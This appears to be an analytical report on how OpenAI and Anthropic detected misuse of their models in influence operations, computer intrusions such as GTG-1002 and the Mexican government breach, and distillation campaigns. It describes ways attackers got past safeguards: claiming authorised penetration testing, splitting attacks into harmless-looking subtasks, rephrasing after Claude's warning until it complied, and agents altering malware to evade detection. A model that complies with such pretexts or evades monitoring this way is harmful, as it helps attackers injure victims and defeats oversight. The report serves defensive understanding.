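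OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, came out in May 2024 and covered three months of work. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent biographies for fake accounts, translate texts and fix simple code. All of them also used material that wasn't AI-generated. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped with volume and translation but didn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

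### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on a scale that Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how far their material spreads, because researchers can observe that without knowing an operation's goal. The examples below follow a hypothetical false story about a school.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
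| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | Fake accounts on X share the story with the same few followers |
| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The same followers also see it on Facebook |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Parents' groups and political groups share it on both sites |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper prints the story |
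| 5 | Prominent people amplify it | A politician comments on it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | A ministry changes its rules for schools |

A high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that try to go viral but finds it limited for those that don't depend on wide exposure. For instance, a thousand insults may stop a dissident from posting even if nobody else reads them, and the campaign could still be only a Category 1.

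Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind an operation it called Dark Clark. It was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category 5. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that they connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

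The operation takes its name from Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a research platform called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators used Clark's name to hire real researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center, many of them original research. It concluded that the researchers had worked in good faith and did not know that Russians were employing them.

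OpenAI had fairly good evidence of who was in charge. The operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports, some of which discussed the center's wage scales and decisions to hire or fire staff. An admirer or outside observer would have had little reason to write about these subjects.

The operation's furthest-reaching hoax started in Peru. The operators said they emailed schools in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis in the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews. The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported that one such event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*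 (2026). After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera supporters.

The politician's response put the operation in Category 5. One could argue for Category 6, since a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken concrete action. But the operators wanted Latin Americans to think worse of Ukraine, and a Polish politician's remark is poor evidence that they succeeded.

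Other hoaxes stayed closer to that aim. A TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and in a fake recording, the Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

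ChatGPT played a fairly small part in the campaign. The operators mainly used it to write reports for a superior, whom OpenAI couldn't identify. They also used it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create the campaign's content.

These reports exposed the operation. OpenAI couldn't see an email sent to a school in Lima, but if the operators used ChatGPT to draft a report boasting about that email, it could see the report. It could then look for public traces of each claim, such as the stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the "Russian underlings" had used AI as a shortcut, much as other people do at work, and that it had helped get them caught.

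OpenAI couldn't take the reports at face value, because the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They claimed credit for graffiti against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and for a false story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked both to Politology, an influence network that grew out of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Given their false claims, OpenAI couldn't tell whether they worked for Politology or were taking credit for a competitor's work.

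Lupa Media, a fact-checking outlet, had reported on the TikTok video in March, about seven months before OpenAI announced the bans. Fact-checkers were therefore dealing with the operation's output long before the public learned who was behind it. The gap doesn't show how long OpenAI took to notice the operation, since the operators may not have used ChatGPT to make the video.

### Fake journalists and a fake institute

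OpenAI announced a second set of bans on the same day, against an Iranian operation it called Bogus Bylines. The operators connected through VPNs and wrote mostly in Persian. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to write emails offering the articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. They also drafted internal reports, as the Russians had. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a company running a campaign for hire, but couldn't identify the company.

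OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, published in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and rated them Category 4. One of the outlets had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people viewed or answered, and OpenAI rated those only Category 2. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference in ratings probably came from where the text appeared.

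The articles often drew few reactions, and some were easier to place than others. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review. The method succeeded more clearly at Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, where NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

The International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, reached fewer people. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, promoted it. They used ChatGPT to write posts about the institute's articles and to write replies to strangers on Substack, a newsletter platform. One user also generated German posts for a channel on the messaging app Telegram. These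 posts criticised Ukraine and the European Union. Another user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

The investigation began with these AI-generated posts. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction was itself a clue for anyone who could read the prompts. The institute's website contained other clues. One article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", from a word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Germans do call it the traffic-light coalition, but neither a German nor an English speaker would use "Svetofor". The article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

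OpenAI's models hadn't produced the website's articles or the institute's reports on national sovereignty. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes credited to the wrong person. The reports used an index that the institute had created, which favoured Russia. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. Most posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

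OpenAI's evidence that Russians controlled the institute is weaker than its evidence about the Social Research Center. OpenAI had no payroll discussions this time, and it said it couldn't determine how the Russian users were connected to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. The institute denied the accusation and argued that third parties who use its name or publications are not necessarily working with it. This is a fair point about the social media posts, but it doesn't explain the copied articles.

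### Chinese operators and other companies' models

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that the company had banned, both probably in China. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs.

The first group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips, then posted these alongside links to real news stories. They also asked for code to automate logins to social media accounts. OpenAI's models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Internal documents again helped reveal the operation, because the users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build believable accounts and keep Facebook from detecting them. OpenAI concluded that they probably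 worked for a private technology company with provincial governments among its clients.

The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. The users specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. OpenAI rated the second group's campaign Category 1 and found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

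OpenAI had a stake in both cases. Accounts connected to the tariff campaign had also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI also needs data centres, so it might be tempted to blame foreigners for local opposition to them. To its credit, it wrote that the data-centre campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion, so the case does not support the idea that China created the opposition.

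Linvill doubted that these were China's best efforts. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* quotes him questioning whether China would use OpenAI's service if it seriously wanted to influence the debate. OpenAI found the choice of its service ironic and couldn't explain it.

An earlier case gives some reason to share his doubts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a single account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement, the person ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", and the reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with the campaign anyway, without OpenAI's models.

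The status reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The staff forged documents, impersonated US officials to intimidate critics, and reported dissidents' accounts for invented violations. They ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own machines. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics. The numbers indicate how much effort went into the operations, but not how many people they reached.

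The refusal worked as intended but probably made little difference to the prime minister. Banning the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer observe the operation.

Other operators have used several hosted models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation recently exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, under the name A2Z. OpenAI made the connection using details that Anthropic had published. Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines also used AI tools besides ChatGPT, according to Johnson, who doesn't name the tools. Some operators come back, such as the Iranian operation STORM-2035, which reappeared among the cases that OpenAI reported in June 2025.

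### Old methods, done faster

OpenAI wrote that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. NPR reports that OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a fake news outlet from 2020 linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election.

The ratings fit this view. Dark Clark reached further than any other operation OpenAI has reported, and it relied on paid researchers and a forged email address. The Chinese campaigns generated comments in bulk and had almost no reach. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

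A Russian operation in the February 2026 report is a closer comparison. Its operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short posts, then published them from various accounts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the accounts were. This is good evidence that AI-generated text doesn't spread by itself, though it doesn't show what would have happened if the operators had written the posts by hand.

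AI may still help in ways that a rating of reach doesn't measure. Linvill thought it did more than save the Iranian operators time, because a few years ago an operation like theirs would have had much more trouble writing English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI can also make operations cheaper, as Harouna Drabo, a journalist who studies information warfare, argues about Russian propaganda in Africa in All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). Lower costs may lead to more campaigns, even if each one looks like a campaign from 2016. OpenAI's count of 30 doesn't show whether that has happened, because it depends on how hard OpenAI looked as well as on how many operations existed.

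The evidence is also incomplete, because a provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. If a propaganda office wrote all its articles with an open-weight model and used ChatGPT only to summarise each week's work for managers, OpenAI would see many internal reports and hardly any propaganda, and might conclude that AI had done little of the writing. The Chinese law-enforcement case was at least partly like this.

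In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI could partly check for this. It had the operators' own descriptions of their methods, and it examined the center's articles, most of which appeared to be the employees' original work. But it didn't necessarily know how the operators had made their other material. The finding that they seldom used ChatGPT for propaganda is solid, but it is less certain that they seldom used any AI for it.

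OpenAI's sample also leans towards operators careless enough to describe a secret operation to a foreign company's chatbot. The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the operators OpenAI caught still had difficulty finding an audience when they used AI. It provides much less information about operators who kept their work on their own computers.

### What outsiders confirmed and what they found first

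Outsiders can check the claims in these reports that rest on public evidence. For *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted people listed on the Burke Institute's website after OpenAI published its findings on the institute. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had no association with it. Some of the other listed experts had died before the institute existed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center said the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

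OpenAI didn't name the outlets that published the fake Iranian journalists, but reporters identified some of them. Middle East Monitor has since taken down the author pages. The posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story.

Social media companies have their own evidence because they can see which accounts post together. Meta banned Stoic, the Israeli firm behind one of the operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report, and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. X appears to have suspended accounts in the network connected to the tariff campaign independently of OpenAI's investigation. This supports OpenAI's judgment that the accounts were fake, since X had reached a similar conclusion from different data.

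These outsiders can confirm that an article is a copy or that an expert never joined an institute, but they couldn't read the prompts, so they have to trust OpenAI about what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. The claim that AI played a small part rests mostly on this private evidence.

Sometimes outsiders find an operator before OpenAI does. In 2026, All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence networks, obtained April and May invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The invoices were for a little over €20 each and listed the address of a building with tourist apartments in Madrid. The group traced the email addresses on them to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic. It told OpenAI, which connected the subscriptions to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and suspended the accounts, some of which were already inactive. Anthropic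 said it was investigating.

OpenAI told the group that the accounts had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done research using public sources. All Eyes on Wagner observed that such requests would not immediately trigger any safeguards. An aid worker might make the same requests. Tevosyan's employer set him apart from an aid worker, and OpenAI learned about that employer from the people who had found his invoices.

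## Computer intrusions carried out with Claude

Hackers can leave much more of their work to a model than a propagandist who has ChatGPT write a comment but still has to post it. This is because models can now act as agents, which use other software, look at the results and choose their next step with little human input. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can run commands on the user's computer and, from there, on other computers the user can reach. A break-in may already be over if Anthropic notices it a week late.

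### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for ways into their networks, collected passwords and copied files. It also studied the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody paid.

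The criminal claimed to be testing security under official support contracts. This cover story was in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads as it works, so it accompanied every request.

Anthropic found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", which presumably means that investigators were searching for misuse without an automated alert to prompt them. This is a little worrying, because a ransom note is much less ambiguous evidence of misuse than a network scan. Anthropic doesn't say whether a classifier had flagged the notes. After banning the accounts, it began developing a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method for its standard enforcement system, which suggests the standard system had missed the case.

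The report also includes cases that Anthropic found in other ways:

| Case | How Anthropic found it | What the users had done |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Threat hunting | Attacked at least 17 organisations in a month |
| Chinese hackers targeting Vietnam | Threat hunting | Run a nine-month campaign and apparently broken into telecoms companies and government databases |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio | Written malware that appeared on a public scanning site within two hours |
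| North Korean hackers | Automatic checks on new accounts | Opened four accounts but sent no prompts |

Anthropic's systems were fastest in the North Korean case. They immediately banned two of the four accounts, and the hackers abandoned the others. But the hackers had used internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already exposed, so Anthropic knew what to look for. The bans also didn't end the hackers' wider campaign, which has since compromised more than 140 victims.

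Briefly's *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware* dismisses account bans as a game of Whack-a-Mole and argues that classifiers encourage attackers to adapt. Both points have some merit, but adapting takes effort, and the North Koreans apparently didn't think two working accounts were worth that effort. The malware developer is a harder problem because code can leave the provider's service and reach the public in two hours, so even a reviewer who reads every flag on the same day may be too late.

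### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

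The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. The software tracked the whole attack, while each copy saw only its own task, which looked legitimate by itself. In a shorter account with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack, such as whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person reviewed the work in two to ten minutes.

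Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. This estimate doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. People still chose the victims, for instance. At the busiest point Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published this as thousands of requests per second and corrected it a day later.

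Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Anthropic says this hid them long enough to launch the campaign, but eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. The hackers had taken data from some victims before Anthropic cut them off.

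Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Ten days is fairly quick for an investigation that had to connect several accounts and dozens of targets, but slow compared with the attack, in which Claude could get from a first scan to a foothold in a victim's network in an afternoon. Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

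### Objections to the GTG-1002 report

Some security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that defenders can look for on their networks. Critics also thought Anthropic had exaggerated how new the attack was. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and only a few of its roughly 30 targets suffered a confirmed break-in.

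Anthropic had acknowledged both facts in the report, but argued that the hackers had done something new by combining ordinary tools into a system that could run with little supervision. That is a reasonable answer, since an attack can save a lot of labour without being original or especially successful. As for the missing evidence, Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some defenders presumably received details that the public didn't.

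Anthropic has published more since then. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how one of the break-ins progressed and confirms that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations. Anthropic's next major threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does include indicators of compromise. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) contrasts it with OpenAI's reports on this point. But the estimate of 80 to 90% is still based on logs that only Anthropic can read.

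### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

That later report came out in September 2026. None of its hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The main espionage case is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The hackers took email from at least eight organisations and stole software for a military drone's vision system. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

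Claude helped at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The hackers also set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, to alter it until it was no longer detected. Normally, when defenders learn to recognise a tool, the attacker has to spend time replacing it. Automation could save much of that time. Anthropic qualifies this conclusion with "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how often the altered malware got past real victims' defences.

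Anthropic also doesn't say how long GTG-20006 used Claude before the company cut off its access. The hacking cases in the report run from December 2025 to August 2026, so the group can't have used the accounts Anthropic caught for longer than that. Outside reports date one part of the operation more precisely. The hackers had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used this access to spread malware to guests. Microsoft (2026) had observed these attacks since early May. The security firm ReliaQuest described some of them on 23 July, and Microsoft published its findings on 31 July.

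The hotel attacks had therefore been going on for almost three months when Microsoft described them. Anthropic may have taken more or less time than that to act, because the hackers may have started using Claude earlier or later than May, and Anthropic may have banned them before Microsoft published anything. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the group.

Risky Bulletin's *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks* pointed out that Microsoft had mentioned that the hackers used AI but hadn't explained how. Anthropic could explain how because it had seen the hackers build their tools and plan attacks. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, expected some journalists to overlook that "the only reason we know is because Anthropic dug into this". That is true of Claude's role, but the hotel attacks had been public for about seven weeks. Agranovich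 also warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody encouraged or required them to continue.

### Why a break-in can look like a security test

Many companies pay testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. The testers scan networks, try passwords and write code that exploits flaws, as criminals would, but with the owner's permission. A request to check whether a password works doesn't show whether the owner has given permission, and GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both exploited this by claiming that their work was authorised.

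An account's history gives the provider much better evidence than a single request does. A security tester hired by a hospital will probably work on that hospital's systems for a couple of weeks and finish with a list of things to fix. An extortionist might start with the same requests, then move on to a church and a government office, copy personal records in bulk and write a ransom note.

A provider has to let part of the attack happen before it can see the sequence. In the GTG-2002 case, the ransom notes were the clearest sign of a crime, but Claude had already copied the data by then. If the provider blocks the first scan instead, it also blocks the hospital's tester. Guru and colleagues describe a compromise for Anthropic's most capable models. The company immediately blocks plainly malicious requests, such as one to develop ransomware, but lets people who do legitimate defensive work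 apply for permission to make more ambiguous ones.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group in the September report with at least two undergraduate members, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. An honest researcher might do the same and report the results to the manufacturer, but GTG-10007 kept its working attacks and tried some against government networks. Anthropic could see this because the group also used Claude for the attacks. If the group had used Claude only to find the flaws, Anthropic would have had much less evidence of misuse.

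An account's history is also less useful when several people use the account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole an API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners' own. Microsoft had the same problem with Storm-2139, but here the thieves used the keys to break into other organisations.

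These periods of three weeks and one month are some of the September report's clearest evidence of delay, and they are very long compared with how quickly the attacks moved. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen access token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors.

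Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and CyberScoop repeated the claim in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The activist's case makes this plausible because one person wrote the attack tools and built a search engine for the stolen data. But skilled individuals broke into organisations long before AI, and Anthropic has no comparison with what the same people could have done without Claude.

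### The study of 832 banned accounts

Threat reports describe unusual cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its own reports are not typical of misuse. To get a broader picture, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts and investigators found others. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

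They found that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Most users were therefore using Claude to prepare attacks.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much help the model could give, and up to 30 for the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six.

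Guru and colleagues think more users are asking for help inside networks they have already broken into, but they admit that better detection may explain some of the rise. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic caught 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones in the first six months, so a third were riskier. If the users stayed the same but Anthropic became two and a half times as good at finding the riskier ones, it would catch 200 and 250 in the next six months, and 56% would be riskier.

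This scenario is plausible because Anthropic built new detectors for this kind of activity after the GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 cases, both of which occurred during the year of the study. The risk score also depends partly on Anthropic's classifiers and on Claude's assessment of each user's skill, so changes in either could affect it. Dangerous use still seems likely to have increased, because the models became much more capable that year, but the study can't show by how much.

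It also can't show how common hacking with Claude is, because it leaves out the accounts that Anthropic missed and doesn't give the total number of accounts. Requiring detailed evidence probably skews the sample towards people who used Claude a lot before Anthropic caught them. The 67.3% figure may be too high, because malware is easier to recognise than a command that a network administrator might also type.

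Anthropic could estimate how common misuse is by having people examine a random sample of all accounts, but the sample would have to be enormous. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a hacker, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 accounts on average to find one. Anthropic could at least publish how many accounts it bans for hacking each month, but Martin noted that its September report gave no such figures for the scale of misuse.

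The study helps in deciding what a monitor should look for, because it shows that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the techniques together and let Claude go from one to the next without waiting for a person. Anthropic is now developing detectors for this kind of behaviour.

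### The breach of Mexican government systems

Anthropic's investigators found GTG-2002, but the cybersecurity firm Gambit Security first revealed another large intrusion. On 25 February 2026 the press reported Gambit's finding that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) puts the theft at 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data.

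Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April to give the affected organisations more time to respond. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit had recovered forensic material showing that one person broke into nine government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

Claude at first warned the hacker that the requests seemed malicious, but it eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026). Gambit's chief strategy officer said Claude also wrote thousands of detailed reports on which systems to attack next and which passwords to use, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*.

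Claude's warning gave Anthropic an early clue. A user who is warned about hacking a government and then keeps rephrasing the request until it works looks much more suspicious than one who makes the same request once. Anthropic could have considered the warning together with the commands that followed. It isn't clear whether its systems flagged the account at the time.

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could interrupt misuse. According to Gambit's dates, the intrusion ended more than a week before the story became public, so the bans may have come too late to protect any data.

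Some Mexican authorities disputed the breach. Gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026) reports that the federal tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its logs, and that the national electoral institute had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco said only federal systems were affected. The bans by Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that somebody misused their models, but they don't show how much data the hacker took or from which agencies.

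OpenAI's role is also unclear. The company said its tools had refused to help the hacker, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). But Gambit's full report describes extensive use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 during the operation. Both accounts could be partly right if the model refused openly malicious requests but answered others that looked harmless, such as questions about how to organise a large set of tax records.

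## Copying models through thousands of accounts

A company that uses Claude to train a rival model may never send a suspicious request, unlike an extortionist, who will probably ask Claude for a ransom note at some point. The company can ask for solutions to programming problems, as many honest customers do, and break Anthropic's rules only by collecting millions of answers and training its own model on them.

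Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a typical prompt from such a campaign. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. An analyst at a bank might write a similar prompt, so it looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

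In that February 2026 account, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer, so the average was under 700 per account:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but spread over a month this would be about 22 exchanges a day. An honest programmer could easily send more, since a coding agent makes a new request at almost every step of a task.

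Lower rate limits would not have helped much. Getting 16 million exchanges in 30 days takes about 5,300 accounts if each is capped at 100 a day, and about 53,000 if each is capped at 10. The lower cap would make Claude useless for most programming, but the three companies would have needed only about twice as many accounts as they already had. OpenAI's early quotas for GPT-3 applications were harder to get around this way, because a developer needed approval for each application.

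### What the three companies wanted

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
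| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, apart from its text. Anthropic also noticed that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Such clues can link accounts without identifying who runs them. Anthropic said it was highly confident about all three companies, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same users on their own services. It didn't publish the metadata.

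DeepSeek's interest in grading shows that a distiller may want a stronger model's scores as well as its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, which the stronger model can supply.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The early catch was only a partial success, because MiniMax still made about four-fifths of all the exchanges.

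*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model, and the report argues that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The three companies' shares were also unequal, and DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. At the same average number of tokens per exchange, that would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

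### Alibaba and the September report

In September 2026 Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the combined February total for three companies. At its peak the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

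The operators wanted reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Traces can be more useful than answers alone for training another model because they show how to reach the answer. To get them, the operators added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning first. A repeated instruction should be fairly easy to search for, so it is surprising that the campaign grew so large. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the campaign, or whether it let some traffic continue to learn more.

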